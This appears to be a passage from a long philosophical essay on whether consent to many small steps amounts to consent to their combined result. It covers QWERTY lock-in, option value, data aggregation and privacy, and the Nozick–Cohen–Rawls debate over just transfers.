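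The clearest losses occur if the designs improve at different rates. Suppose all farmers are alike, and A is worth 10 + a to them and B is worth 8 + 3b, where a and b are the numbers of earlier buyers of each design. The first buyer chooses A, because 10 is more than 8, and so does everyone after her, because A improves with each purchase while B stays at 8. The third buyer gets 12. She would have got 14 if she and the two buyers before her had all chosen B, and the gap widens by 2 with each later buyer. Every farmer took the better pump on offer, and none is worse off than at the start, so the complaint is about a missed alternative. Later farmers can refuse A, but then they get only the undeveloped version of B. They had no say in the early purchases that left them with these options.

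### The dispute over the QWERTY keyboard

The standard example of lock-in is the QWERTY keyboard. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) traces the layout to a typewriter that Remington began to make in 1873, whose inventor, Christopher Sholes, had rearranged the keys to stop the typebars jamming. At the start of the 1880s there were only about 5,000 of these machines in the United States, and rivals soon offered other layouts. But when people began to learn touch typing, they learned it on Remington's layout. Employers bought machines that trained typists could use, which gave new typists more reason to learn the same layout. Manufacturers could change their keys cheaply, but typists could not easily retrain, so between about 1895 and 1905 the main producers of rival machines began to offer QWERTY too.

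David concluded that competition had settled on "the wrong system", based partly on US Navy experiments in the 1940s with a keyboard layout that August Dvorak had helped design. The experiments indicated that faster typing on this layout would repay the cost of retraining within ten days.

Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, replied that there was almost no evidence that QWERTY was worse than Dvorak's layout. The ergonomic studies they cited gave Dvorak an advantage of roughly 2 to 6%, far below the 20 to 40% that Apple was advertising when David wrote. The Navy's evidence was also weak. Galbraith and Kay (2025) report in *Hidden in Plain Sight* that Dvorak himself, then a lieutenant commander, ran the 1944 study and wrote the report. In 1956 a government trial with 20 typists found that those using his layout were less accurate, and it recommended against switching.

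Liebowitz and Margolis also object more generally, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995), that an early choice can have lasting effects without doing any harm, as when a whim decides which side someone parts his hair on for life. People may also regret a choice that was sensible given what they knew at the time. They count neither case as a market failure, a term they reserve for cases where people could have recognised and reached a better result, or still could, but have not.

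Liebowitz and Margolis expect such cases to be rare because anyone who can see a large loss has a reason to act. If somebody owned design B, for example, they could sell the first pump at a discount of 3 and recover the money from later buyers. Arthur's model excludes this by assuming that both technologies are open to everyone. They add that if arranging a switch would cost more than it would gain, keeping the existing technology is not a mistake. This is a reasonable test of efficiency, but it doesn't settle whether anyone authorised the result, since a typist may have had no say in the standard even if asking her would have cost too much.

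In 2009, Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan used laboratory markets to test whether people get stuck with an inferior product. According to Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021), they found no case in which people did, and concluded that "the danger lies more in the minds of theorists" than in real markets. This result is evidence against the view that people easily get stuck, though no laboratory can reproduce the years that typists had spent using one layout.

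In *Separating Myth from Probability* (2011), Neil Kay found strong support for David and Arthur, but he and Galbraith now argue that QWERTY was neither inferior nor an accident. On Sholes's machine, jams were most likely when a typist used two neighbouring typebars in succession. In typing the 145,000 words of Mark Twain's *Life on the Mississippi*, a typist would do this 146 times with QWERTY and 2,358 times with Dvorak's layout.

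So QWERTY was a good design for the first typewriters. That doesn't rule out lock-in, since Arthur thought it most often happens when people adopt a technology for good reasons and then cannot leave it when conditions change. Galbraith and Kay's better argument is that computer users can now rearrange their keys very easily, yet hardly any give up QWERTY. They would still have to relearn typing, which is probably not worth the trouble if the gain is only a few per cent. QWERTY is therefore good evidence that an early choice can last more than a century, but not that people lose much by it.

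### When later consent means less

Even when nobody makes a mistake, earlier choices can change what we can learn from a later "yes". The simplest case is when the alternative disappears, as it did for the rail passengers of Ithaca. Suppose people pay by card a little more often each year because it is quicker, so banks remove cash machines and shops stop accepting notes. A customer who now agrees to let a card company record everything she buys shows that she prefers this to going without groceries. Ten years earlier, her agreement would have shown that she preferred it to paying cash. Nobody has threatened or deceived her, so her consent may well be valid, but we can no longer infer much from it about whether the change was an improvement.

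People can also come to want what they have. The philosopher Jon Elster discussed this in *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. For Elster, a preference is *adaptive* if it has adjusted to what is possible through a process that the person neither controls nor notices. This excludes deliberately training oneself to be content with less and learning from experience that one had been wrong.

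Suppose a village puts up one street lamp a year. At the start, residents would have hated to lose the night sky, but after thirty years they like the light and say they don't miss the stars. They may have learned that well-lit streets are pleasant, or they may have got used to what they could no longer avoid. Elster suggested that the two differ in whether the old preference returns when the old conditions do. If the village turned off its lamps for a few months, residents who went back to preferring the dark had probably just adapted to the light, while those who still wanted the lamps back had probably learned that they were better off with them.

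The chain argument cannot account for such a change, because it uses a single set of preferences to compare the first state with the last. The villagers originally preferred the dark village but later came to prefer the lit one. Judging the result by their later preferences makes it too easy to approve of, since people who adapt to whatever they get will approve of almost anything. But if the earlier preferences are used, people's old views override their current ones indefinitely, even if they had good reasons to change their minds.

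Finally, the people who agreed may no longer be there. David Hume made this point in "Of the Original Contract" (1748), arguing against the theory that governments get their authority from an agreement among their subjects. He accepted that government may have begun with some kind of consent, but denied that the consent of distant ancestors could bind people now. He also rejected the reply that people consent by staying in the country, because a poor peasant who speaks no foreign language and lives from day to day has no real choice about leaving. Hume compared him to a man carried onto a ship while asleep, who could get off only by jumping into the sea.

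Hume noted that if human generations replaced one another all at once, as silkworms and butterflies do, each new generation could choose its own government. But people come and go continuously. Suppose a village votes unanimously to sell its common land, and each year 2% of residents, chosen at random, leave or die and are replaced by newcomers. About half of the voters are still there after 35 years and a fifth after 80, but a whole new village never arrives at once and gets to vote again.

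In 1789 Thomas Jefferson suggested a remedy: laws and public debts should expire after about 19 years unless people renewed them. He had calculated from mortality tables that most of the adults alive at any time would be dead by then. James Madison objected that some debts pay for improvements that benefit later generations, who can fairly be asked to help repay them. Jefferson's remedy is also much less useful for physical changes, because houses built on the common remain after the vote that allowed them expires.

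### The value of keeping a choice open

When people take a step that cannot be undone, they lose the chance to use what they learn later, in addition to any immediate effects. Economists call the value of keeping that chance *option value*, or more strictly *quasi-option value*. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, worked out the idea in 1974.

Suppose a village is deciding whether to drain a marsh, which it could never restore afterward. Draining it now brings in 10 this period and 40 in the next. If the village waits, it earns nothing this period but learns by the next whether the marsh prevents floods. There is a 50% chance that it does, in which case keeping the marsh is worth 70 in the second period. Otherwise, keeping it is worth nothing.

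| Plan | If the marsh prevents floods | If it doesn't | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drain now | 10 + 40 = 50 | 10 + 40 = 50 | 50 |
| Never drain | 70 | 0 | 35 |
| Wait, then decide | 70 (keep it) | 40 (drain it) | 55 |

Waiting is worth 55 to the village, more than draining now (50) or never draining (35). A village that considered only the last two options would drain now. If it waited and learned nothing, it would drain in the second period and get 40, so the chance to act on the new information adds 15. Draining now earns 10 more than draining in the second period but gives up that 15.

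Option value depends on how much people can expect to learn. If nobody were going to study the marsh, waiting would just lose 10. Sometimes people can learn only by acting, in which case draining one corner as a trial may be better than leaving the whole marsh alone.

### How much agreement an irreversible step needs

The marsh example also shows how sure the village should be before it drains a marsh. If it drains one that would have prevented floods, it gets 50 instead of 70 and loses 20. If it waits when the marsh is useless, it gets 40 instead of 50 and loses 10. The first loss is twice the second, so the village should drain only if it is more than two-thirds sure that the marsh is useless. If it could restore the marsh cheaply, it could drain it with less confidence.

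A two-thirds vote doesn't necessarily show a high degree of confidence, since even a unanimous vote adds little evidence if everyone relies on the same mistaken report. A better reason to require a large majority is that a minority that loses the marsh can't try to win it back in a later vote, as it could with a reversible decision. It seems fair to ask for more agreement before imposing that kind of loss on people.

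Refusing to act can also be irreversible. If a town needs a two-thirds vote to repair a medieval bridge and only 60% support the repair, the bridge may fall into the river. A rule that always makes action harder than inaction would then favour the irreversible outcome. The rule should instead require a supermajority for whichever choice rules out more options that people may later want, though people will sometimes disagree about which choice that is.

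Even a unanimous vote lacks the consent of people who are not yet born. Present voters can try to consider future people's interests and avoid closing off choices unnecessarily, but that isn't the same as having their consent. If it were always wrong to make a permanent change without the consent of everyone it will affect, it would be wrong to build a city or have children. So the lack of future people's consent isn't enough on its own to rule out a permanent change, but it is a reason to ask for a stronger justification than the agreement of present voters.

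It can also be hard to say which step is irreversible. In the original windpump market, A's chance of winning is 50% at the start, two-thirds when it is one pump ahead, and five-sixths when it is two ahead. The next purchase of A locks the market in, but it adds one-sixth to the probability, the same as each of the two before it. A rule that required wide agreement only for that purchase would come too late to protect most of the choice the farmers had at the start.

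## What a person's consent covers

The farmers who bought windpumps of design A agreed to buy pumps. Nobody would say that they agreed to the end of design B, although their purchases brought it about. The same doubt arises when people give permission instead of buying something. The woman who let a thousand operators each add one volt had permitted every turn of the dial, but it was doubtful that she had permitted the agony. Someone who thinks she had could argue like this:

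1. She consented to A.
2. She consented to B.
3. A and B together bring about C.
4. Therefore, she consented to C.

### From the parts to the whole

This inference combines two moves, and either can fail. The first goes from permission for A and permission for B to permission for both. A woman tells her brother on Monday that he may borrow her car on Saturday, and on Tuesday that he may borrow her bicycle. If he takes both, she can't get to work. He has permission for each, but he should realise that she was offering a choice.

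The second move goes from permission for both acts to permission for whatever they cause. But as Keiser (2022) points out in *The Case for Consent Pluralism*, consent is directed at a particular act. That act can have effects that the person consenting doesn't know about. Nitroglycerin relieves chest pain, and sildenafil, best known as Viagra, also treats high blood pressure in the lungs. Most patients can safely take either one alone, but together they can cause a dangerous fall in blood pressure. Suppose one doctor gives a patient nitroglycerin and another gives her sildenafil, each with her consent, and she collapses. All three premises seem true, yet she did not consent to collapsing.

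The inference can fail even when both consents are valid. With these two drugs, one of the premises is probably false if the second doctor knew about the first drug or should have checked. Doctors know not to combine them, so he failed to tell the patient something she needed to know, and her consent to the second drug was not valid. But two new drugs could interact in a way nobody could have predicted. Her consent to each would then be as good as consent to treatment ever is, and she still wouldn't have consented to the result. Nor would anyone have wronged her, because her collapse would have been an accident.

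### Secrets that no single disclosure reveals

Personal data can interact in a similar way. A woman lets a supermarket record what she buys, a map app record where she goes and a fitness company record her pulse. A data broker buys all three records. He works out from her vitamin purchases, clinic visits and rising heart rate that she is pregnant, though she has told nobody.

The law professor Daniel Solove argues in *Privacy Self-Management and the Consent Dilemma* (2013) that people cannot control their data by deciding about one disclosure at a time, because many harms come from combining data that different organisations collect over time. He calls the usual legal approach "privacy self-management", in which the law gives people rights over their data and leaves them to weigh the costs and benefits. Some of its failures are practical. Solove cites a 2006 study in which only 20% of people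 read privacy notices most of the time, and another in which 0.5% of bank customers had used their right to opt out. Better notices might improve these figures, but even rational, well-informed people could not foresee what their data might reveal in combination.

If the shopper has already disclosed n facts, one more can combine with some or all of them in

2ⁿ − 1

ways. That is 1,023 ways for ten earlier facts and more than a million for twenty. Most of these combinations reveal nothing of interest, but she can't tell which ones do. The count also leaves out what she will disclose later and what other people disclose about her.

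Brookings' *Databuse* is less sympathetic, arguing that people hand over most of this material knowingly, often for some benefit, and often on the understanding that somebody will aggregate it to learn about them. This is a serious objection, because a general permission can cover discoveries that nobody expected. A politician who lets a biographer read all her letters can't complain that he had no right to learn about an affair she had forgotten. It is less clear that the shopper gave anyone such a general permission. Lovato, Allard and colleagues (2022), in *Limits of Individual Consent and Models of Distributed Consent*, note that terms of service are typically broad enough to allow many uses of the data, but argue that consent cannot extend to actions the user could not have considered.

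The drugs interact by themselves once they are in the patient's body, but somebody has to decide to combine the data, so the broker could ask the shopper before doing so. Solove traces the current approach to a 1973 US government report, which included the principle that people should be able to stop organisations from using their data for new purposes without consent. Asking again would help if the request said what the broker hoped to find out. If it only asked to "combine your data with data from our partners", she would be no better able to judge the result than before.

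### What fixes the limits of a permission

*The Scope of Consent* (Dougherty 2021) defines the *scope* of someone's consent as the range of actions that she permits by giving it. Woodard, in *Review of Tom Dougherty, The Scope of Consent*, explains the main accounts of scope with the example of whether a friend may bring his dog when an owner lets him stay in her summer home.

On the mental account, a friend may bring his dog if the property owner intends to release him from his duty not to. The successful communication account also requires him to understand that she intends this. Dougherty rejects both accounts because of cases in which the owner makes a mistake. For example, she tells her friend to bring his dog, believing that it is a golden retriever, but it is a Labrador. Surely he may bring it, even if she privately meant to exclude Labradors.

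Dougherty proposes instead that an action falls within the scope of a person's consent if the evidence sufficiently supports interpreting her as intending to permit it. That evidence includes any that the person acting has a duty to gather, and how much is enough depends partly on how bad a misunderstanding would be. The friend can consider what hosts usually allow and what he knows about this one, or he can ask her.

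Alexander, Hurd and Westen maintain in *Consent Does Not Require Communication* that consent is an attitude, which can change what others may do even if nobody communicates it. Bolinger (2019) explains in *Moral Risk and Communicating Consent* that people who hold this view separate permission from blame. On this view, someone who borrows a mug after its owner insincerely says yes has no permission, but he isn't to blame. A defender of the view could say the same about the friend with the Labrador, and Woodard thinks Dougherty doesn't address this reply. Keiser argues that attitudes and behaviour can each create permissions, depending on the context.

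The three accounts of scope give different answers about the data broker.

| What fixes the scope | When the shopper's consent covers the broker's inference |
|---|---|
| Her intention | She meant to permit companies to combine the records for such purposes |
| Successful communication | She meant to permit this, and the companies understood that she did |
| Evidence | The evidence, including any that the companies should have gathered, sufficiently supports reading her agreement this way |

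She does not consent to an inference, on any of these accounts, just because her separate disclosures made it possible. Dougherty's account is the only one on which her consent might cover an inference she never thought of, for instance if everybody knew that shops sold their records for this purpose. Woodard objects that this account is hard to apply, because it means weighing conventions, personal history, the stakes and what both sides must reasonably accept as evidence. A broker with records of millions of strangers would find this much harder than a friend with a dog, who can settle most of it with a phone call.

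People can also set limits themselves. Chadha's *Conditional Consent* distinguishes conditions on what someone's consent permits from conditions on whether she consents at all. A patient might agree to the second drug but not to having it within a day of the first, or agree to it only if nobody has given her the first. Either condition would have protected her, but she would have needed to know about the interaction to think of setting one.

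### Results that are foreseen, foreseeable or only risked

Some results are hard to separate from the act that produces them. Someone who agrees to a tattoo agrees to a lasting mark, because that is what a tattoo is. A patient who knows that an operation always leaves a scar can't complain about the scar, even if she would rather not have one. It is less clear whether her consent covers an infection that follows one operation in a hundred.

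Roughly, the legal doctrine of *assumption of risk* bars a person from claiming damages for an injury if she knowingly and voluntarily accepted the danger that caused it. In 1929 New York's highest court applied it to a man who had fractured his kneecap on the Flopper, a moving belt at Coney Island that made people fall over. Judge Benjamin Cardozo held that people who take part in such a sport accept its obvious and necessary dangers. He added that the case would have been different if the dangers had been hidden, or if there had been so many accidents that the ride was plainly too dangerous to continue unchanged.

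Knowing about a danger doesn't always mean accepting it. In *Smith v Baker* (1891), the House of Lords sided with a railway labourer injured by a falling stone. He had kept working although he knew that a crane regularly swung stones over his head, but most of the judges did not think this showed that he had agreed to bear the risk. Accepting a risk is also different from permitting the result. A baseball spectator accepts that a stray ball might hit her, but she doesn't give anyone permission to throw one at her.

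The doctrine doesn't settle what happens when risks accumulate. Someone who accepts an independent 1% risk of injury a hundred times has a chance of

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

of being hurt at least once. If she knew that there would be about a hundred occasions, it seems fair to say that she accepted the total, since she had everything she needed to work it out. It seems less fair if a hundred different people each asked her once and she had no idea how many more would ask. Interactions are different again. If each of two drugs carries a 1% risk but the combination carries a 30% risk, she could not have arrived at 30% by adding up the risks that she accepted.

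### Taking consent back

A person who sees a bad result coming can usually withdraw her permission. In *Fickle Consent*, Dougherty asks why. In one of his examples, Bethany told him last week that he could cut across her lawn today. Yesterday she wrongly decided that he was responsible for her garden gnome's disappearance, and she withdrew her permission. He can prove his innocence and knows that she will later say he could have crossed, but he may not cross now. Her consent did not bind her to her first answer as a promise would have.

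Dougherty doesn't think respect for autonomy explains why present refusal takes priority, because Bethany also made last week's decision herself, and holding people to their old promises doesn't seem to violate their autonomy. He argues instead that a rule giving priority to present refusal serves people better. People learn things and make mistakes, so it is safer if they can take back access to their homes and bodies. A man in love may tell his boyfriend to come in whenever he likes, and he needs to be able to withdraw that permission if they become enemies. The rule is also easier to follow, since we can ask someone what she wants now but have to rely on memory for what she said before. Dougherty makes exceptions for some binding contracts, such as leases, and for people who refuse while in an unsuitable state of mind.

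He also considers a rule that would combine a person's past and present answers into an "overall consent". He doubts that there is a well-defined way to combine them, and thinks people could not easily apply such a rule in everyday life. He is discussing changes of mind about one act, but adding up consents to many different acts seems at least as difficult.

Withdrawing consent stops the next step without undoing the earlier ones. Suppose Bethany has let her neighbours cross the lawn for years, and five hundred crossings have worn a path. If she now refuses, nobody may add to the path, but it remains, and everyone who helped make it had her permission. The right to withdraw is most useful when damage builds up slowly and visibly, as it does on a lawn. It helps the shopper much less, because the broker will still know she is pregnant after she deletes the map app.

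### When friends' consent exposes someone else

Even if the shopper had refused every request, other people's disclosures could have revealed what she withheld. *Data Protection's Composition Problem* mentions deducing a Facebook user's sexual preferences without looking at anything the user has shared. Lovato and colleagues cite an estimate that a person's social ties alone can provide about 95% of the accuracy attainable in predicting that person.

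One paper proposes "distributed consent", which makes one user's sharing depend on her friends' privacy settings. In its simulations, each user has one of three settings.

| Setting | Who receives the user's data | Can an outside app read the account directly? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (the default) | All friends | Yes |
| 1 | All friends | No |
| 2 (distributed consent) | Only friends at setting 1 or 2 | No |

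Suppose Ada is at setting 0, Ben at 1 and Cem at 2, and Ben is friends with both Ada and Cem. An app on Ada's account can read her data and whatever Ben shares with her. Cem would share nothing with Ada, but he shares with Ben, so a sophisticated app may still infer things about Cem from what it learns about Ben.

Lovato and colleagues ran the model on anonymised records of real Facebook friendships. They assumed that a third of users care about privacy and choose setting 1 or 2, while the rest keep the default. An attacker controls a small share of the accounts at setting 0 and can observe people up to two friendships away. When nobody has adopted distributed consent, an attacker who controls 1% of those accounts can observe at least 90% of users. The arithmetic is the same as for accumulating risks. If someone has a hundred friends at setting 0, there is a 63% chance that the attacker controls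 at least one of them, even before counting friends of friends.

Distributed consent made little difference against this attack when very few people used it. Once about one in five users had adopted it, the share of people the attacker could observe began to fall sharply. When a third of users had adopted it, close to half of all accounts were safe, although the settings blocked only about 22% of the data flow. Some people who had not adopted it were also safer because their friends had. Lovato and colleagues also checked whether the protected users could still reach one another through their friendships, and found that a large connected group of them emerged when roughly 25% of the users who care about privacy, rather than of all users, had adopted distributed consent.

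Protecting people was harder across two platforms, because an attacker who could move between them needed a user to be exposed on just one of them. The benefits of distributed consent began to appear only when about 90% of the people using it kept the same setting on both.

These results come from a simulation, so they don't measure how many people would choose such a setting. The model also assumes that users share similar amounts of data and that their settings are unrelated to how many friends they have. Lovato and colleagues point out that well-known people might choose stricter settings but also face more attacks. Each user still decides only about her own account, even when the data concern a group that might have a claim to decide together.

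### The case for a narrow view

On a narrow view, consent covers the acts a person agreed to, along with results that are part of those acts or that she knowingly accepted, but not everything the acts bring about together. The main argument for this view is that giving consent means giving up a complaint. If consent covered every remote result, the shopper who accepted a loyalty card would have given up her objection to the broker's inference, and perhaps to whatever an insurer or employer did with it, even though she had never considered these things.

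If a person's consent covered results that neither side had thought of, she would have to protect herself by investigating every remote consequence before agreeing to anything, or by refusing almost everything. Either would defeat much of the purpose of consent. Bolinger argues that consent lets people take part in valuable activities that would otherwise be impermissible or too morally risky, and that it can do this only if others can tell whether someone has given it. The two sides can hardly tell whether she has permitted a result that neither has thought of.

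Another argument for limiting consent to what a person was asked to permit is that valid consent requires little understanding. According to *Understanding, Communication, and Consent*, a competent person who acts voluntarily gives valid consent if she understands that she is consenting, how to give or refuse consent, and what the other person is asking her to permit. This standard seems reasonable if her consent permits only what the other person asked about. If it also covered every later result, people could permit a great deal that they didn't understand. So anyone who wants consent to cover more should probably also require people to understand more before they give it.

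On the narrow view, the woman with the thousand operators didn't consent to the result, even though she could have stopped them at any time. That doesn't mean she can blame them for it. Similarly, a man who spends his savings on one restaurant dinner after another hasn't consented to being poor, but no restaurant has wronged him.

On the narrow view, he agreed to every dinner but never consented to his poverty. That doesn't tell us whether anything is wrong with the result. Many outcomes need nobody's consent, and the philosopher Robert Nozick held that the result of just steps never needs any beyond the consent to the steps. A step can also be wrong even with permission. Renzo (2022), in *Defective Normative Powers*, gives the example of someone who lends a friend her car for an unimportant trip. The friend doesn't violate her right by taking it, but he may still be acting wrongly if her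 family will badly miss it. Similarly, the broker might act wrongly even if the shopper had permitted the inference, for instance if he sold it to an employer who avoids hiring pregnant women.

So a judgment about the total needs some standard besides the separate permissions. In *Disconsents*, Levinson and Pozen (2026) survey many areas of American law and conclude that changing consent rules will typically not be enough to protect vulnerable people. Solove thinks we should assess the benefits and drawbacks of privacy cumulatively, and for society as well as for individuals, but he recognises that people disagree about whether the benefits of a particular use of data outweigh its drawbacks. A law against combining shopping records with location data would protect the pregnant woman, but it would overrule customers who would gladly accept the combination for a discount.

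## Whether fair steps guarantee a fair result

Customers who wanted the discount could object that nobody had cheated them, so the law should not correct the result. The American philosopher Robert Nozick gave the best-known defence of this objection in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), where he argued that whatever people reach from a just starting point by just steps is itself just. On this view, the result needs no separate consent, and the state may not correct it merely because it looks bad.

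### Wilt Chamberlain and his fans

Nozick asks the reader to begin with whatever distribution of money she thinks just, perhaps an equal one. Wilt Chamberlain, one of the biggest draws in American basketball, then signs a contract that gives him 25 cents from every ticket to his team's home games. Fans drop the coins into a separate box with his name on it. Over the season a million people come, and he ends up with $250,000, far more than anyone else. Nozick's argument that the new distribution is just goes like this:

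1. The first distribution is just, so each fan is entitled to her money.
2. Each fan freely gives Chamberlain 25 cents of it.
3. Someone who freely transfers what she is entitled to takes a just step.
4. Whatever arises from a just situation by just steps is itself just.
5. Therefore, the new distribution is just.

Nozick compared just transfers to the steps of a logical proof. Valid rules of inference lead from true premises only to true conclusions, however long the proof. The chain argument has a similar form, but it carries each person's preferences, rather than justice, from step to step. It requires everyone affected to agree to every step, whereas Nozick requires only the agreement of the people who make the transfer. His conclusion is correspondingly weaker, since it doesn't imply that anyone is better off at the end.

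Nozick aimed the example at theories that call a distribution just only if it fits a pattern, such as equality or reward according to need. People who spend their money as they like will soon upset any such pattern. A government that wanted to preserve it would have to keep taking money back or forbid what he called "capitalist acts between consenting adults".

If a just step means one that never turns a just situation into an unjust one, the fourth premise is true by definition, and critics will question the third. If it means a step in which nobody wrongs anybody, the third premise is easier to accept but the fourth may be false. The Oxford philosopher G. A. Cohen offered a counterexample. A rolling pin rolls out of its owner's door and down the hill into a neighbour's house, and the neighbour mistakes it for one she had mislaid. Nobody has done wrong, but she now has something that belongs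 to him. Nozick could answer that this isn't a transfer. The principle then depends entirely on free transfers, and Cohen's main objections concern those.

### A state built from shares in people

Near the end of the book, Nozick extends the principle to an imagined case in which people sell shares in themselves to raise money. Each person divides control over her life into separate rights, such as the right to decide what work she looks for, what she wears or whether she smokes, and offers some of them for sale. Buyers treat the shares as a joke at first, but then sellers think of rights that others would find useful. Tax rights let their holders decide where part of a seller's income goes, and draft rights let them decide when she fights and against whom.

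Some people who sell shares in themselves end up almost wholly under the control of one buyer or a small group. Nozick says of this domination that "it itself is not unjust", because it came about through voluntary exchanges from a starting point that was not unjust. Some people still find it intolerable, and new sellers limit how many of their shares one buyer may hold. Ownership spreads, and shareholders' meetings multiply, including one about a man's hairstyle and another about how he lives. Eventually everyone gathers for three days of trading, and each person leaves with exactly one share in every right over every person, including herself. The shareholders can now decide everything for everybody at a single meeting. When it gets too crowded, they restrict it to people who can cast at least 100,000 votes, including proxies. Nozick calls the system *demoktesis*, ownership of the people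 by the people, and it looks very much like a democratic state.

The shareholders regard this as an even trade. If only Ada, Ben, Cem and Dora took part, Ada would trade three quarters of herself for a quarter of each of the others, so her holdings would still add up to one whole person. Her control would not add up in the same way, because she would have only one vote in four on whether she smokes, which she used to decide alone.

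Nozick makes the point with a story about a slave whose master grows kinder by stages and then lets his 10,000 other slaves vote on what she may do. In the ninth and last stage, they count her vote with theirs, but it matters only if the others are exactly tied. If each of the others voted by coin toss, they would tie about 0.8% of the time. Nozick asks at which stage she stopped being a slave.

Nozick meant the story of the shares to make a state larger than the minimal one look "quite unattractive", as he wrote in his preface. He had argued that the only justifiable state is a minimal one, which protects people from force, theft and fraud and enforces contracts. For a larger state to arise without violating anyone's rights, people would have to sell it the powers it uses, and real citizens have not sold them. Nozick also did not think that an imaginary sale could replace a real one. If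 an institution could have arisen justly only with everyone's consent, and some actual person would refuse, he counts it as unjust. *Demoktesis* (2016), an article on this chapter, also attributes to Nozick the claim that democracy gradually takes away people's ownership of themselves, and argues that this objection works only against certain conceptions of democracy.

Some young people refuse to join. A few board members say that they tacitly consented by growing up under the corporation's protection, but few people are convinced. The shareholders then invite them to leave, though no settlement on Mars has lasted more than six months. The young people propose to buy land and live on it as they wish, but the convention's rules forbid any land from leaving the corporation's control. Essential Scholars (2023), in a primer on Nozick, reads the story as one in which the minority loses its rights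 because the majority acts as if people had transferred rights that they never did. This reading fits the young people better than the original sellers, who did sell the right to overrule them.

The rule about land is awkward for Nozick. If every owner at the convention agreed to it, later buyers get the land with that condition attached, just as a house can come with a right of way across its garden. The young people then have nowhere to live on their own terms, even though everyone who brought this about dealt freely in their own property. Nozick recounts the quarrel without settling it. Anyone who thinks the young people have a complaint of justice must either find a wrongful step or give up the fourth premise.

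### What the fans agreed to

In *Robert Nozick and Wilt Chamberlain*, first published in 1977, Cohen (2009) objects that the fans agreed to a payment and not to the power it creates. Each fan thinks watching Chamberlain is worth 25 cents, but she may not have considered what one man can do with $250,000, or what her society would be like once many people had become rich in the same way. In a passage quoted by the blog Philosophy, et cetera (2005), Cohen says that one reason to limit what anyone may hold is to prevent "an unacceptable amount of power over others". He also points out that a fan willing to pay 25 cents to see Chamberlain play might have preferred the money to go into a common fund rather than to Chamberlain.

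On the narrow view of what consent covers, Cohen is right that the fans didn't consent to the new distribution. But Nozick can grant this, because he claims only that the distribution doesn't need their consent. To reach a different conclusion, Cohen has to add that power over other people needs a justification that a series of payments can't provide. Many people will accept this about the power to sway elections, but hardly anyone will extend it to the power to buy a bigger car.

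Cohen's argument supports the claim that fans who care about equality might willingly accept a rule against such payments, as Basu's workers might accept a ban on dangerous contracts. But a fan who still wants to pay would lose a freedom she had. Jacobin's *How Capitalism Undermines Freedom* (2024) therefore goes too far in crediting Cohen with showing that it is absurd to think we must accept an unequal society to preserve liberty.

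### People who bought no ticket

Nozick's answer to third parties who might object is that they still have everything they had before the fans paid Chamberlain.

Cohen replied that what a person can do with her holdings depends on what other people hold. Suppose ten families each want one of ten houses for sale, and each has $100,000 to spend. None can outbid the others, so all ten can buy. Then a basketball player with $2 million offers $101,000 for each house. The families still have their $100,000, so Nozick's claim about their holdings is true, but they have lost the chance to buy a house, which probably mattered more to them.

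Nozick could say that buyers who are priced out never had a right to buy at the old price. If they had, everyone who bid for anything would need the permission of all the other bidders. He argues similarly that four men who propose to the same woman shouldn't get a vote on whom she marries, even though her decision affects them. In another of his examples, twenty-six women all rank twenty-six men in the same order, and the men also agree on how they rank the women. The two favourites marry, then the next two, until the last pair can only marry each other or stay single. Nozick holds that their choice is still voluntary, because the other couples had every right to marry as they did. Cohen objected to this view of freedom because it implies that a murderer is not unfree in prison as long as the state had the right to put him there.

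The marriages show that people can narrow someone's options without treating her unjustly, but not that this is always so. Nozick himself makes an exception. He holds that nobody may take the only water hole in a desert and charge what he likes, or reach the same position by buying one water hole after another from willing sellers. Nozick adapted this limit, which he calls a proviso, from John Locke's condition that someone who takes things out of common ownership must leave enough for others. It applies to the whole of what a person has accumulated, so Nozick's theory already contains a test of cumulative outcomes. The test is weak because it compares people with how they would have fared if nobody had been able to make such things his property. Nozick expected markets to pass it nearly always, and the ten families would probably have no case under it.

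Cohen was also concerned about people who are not yet born. The player's daughter will inherit ten houses and the families' children will inherit none, though none of these children has taken any of the steps or consented to them. Nozick's principle doesn't require their consent, because the player's right to give away what he owns is enough. Nozick later reconsidered this, and in *The Examined Life* (1989) he proposed that people should be able to leave their children what they had earned themselves, but not what they had inherited. The player could then leave the houses to his daughter, but she couldn't leave them to her own children.

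### Rawls on background justice

John Rawls, Nozick's colleague at Harvard, thought that rules for individual transfers could never be enough to guarantee a fair result. He explained why in his 1977 essay "The Basic Structure as Subject". The basic structure is a society's main institutions and how they fit together. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position*, it includes the constitution, the economic system with its laws of property and contract, and the family. The argument can be put in six steps.

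1. An agreement is fair only if people make it in fair conditions.
2. Each agreement changes, usually very slightly, the conditions in which people make later ones.
3. The combined effect depends on chance and on what many other people do, so the parties to an agreement can't foresee it.
4. Many agreements that are fair when people make them can therefore erode the conditions that later agreements need.
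5. A rule that told individuals to prevent this would demand knowledge they don't have.
6. So institutions have to correct the combined effect as it builds up.

Rawls called these fair conditions *background justice*. They include similar prospects and similar chances of influencing politics for people with the same talent and willingness to use it, whatever class they come from. Large concentrations of wealth threaten both kinds of equality.

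What mathematicians call the yard-sale model shows how even-handed deals can produce such a concentration. Two traders start with 100 each. In each deal, a fair coin decides which of them wins a fifth of what the poorer one owns. After the first deal they have 120 and 80. The next stake is 16, so they move either to 136 and 64 or to 104 and 96. Even if the first loser wins the second deal, he has only 96. Neither trader can expect to gain or lose by any single deal, but if they continue long enough, one of them is practically certain to end up with almost everything. (The swings die out only when the poorer trader has next to nothing left to stake.)

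Suppose that after every deal a tax takes 5% of what each trader has and returns half the proceeds to each. Traders with 120 and 80 would then have 119 and 81. However the coin falls, the poorer trader now has at least 5 after tax, and neither has to change how they trade. The model shows that step 4 is possible, but it leaves out the gains that real trade usually brings to both sides, so we can't use it to infer whether, or how quickly, real fortunes concentrate.

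Rawls took his own example from basketball. In the professional draft, the champions choose new players last, which keeps the league evenly matched from year to year. The champions did nothing wrong by winning, and the rule doesn't interfere with any game. Similarly, in a society, contract law governs people's dealings with one another, while inheritance taxes and public support for education keep background conditions fair, so people can make agreements without tracking their cumulative effect.

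Rawls thought this also answered Nozick's complaint about constant interference, because everyone knows the taxes in advance and can plan around them. Chamberlain is entitled to whatever the rules let him keep, so if those rules include a tax on high incomes, he was never entitled to the whole $250,000.

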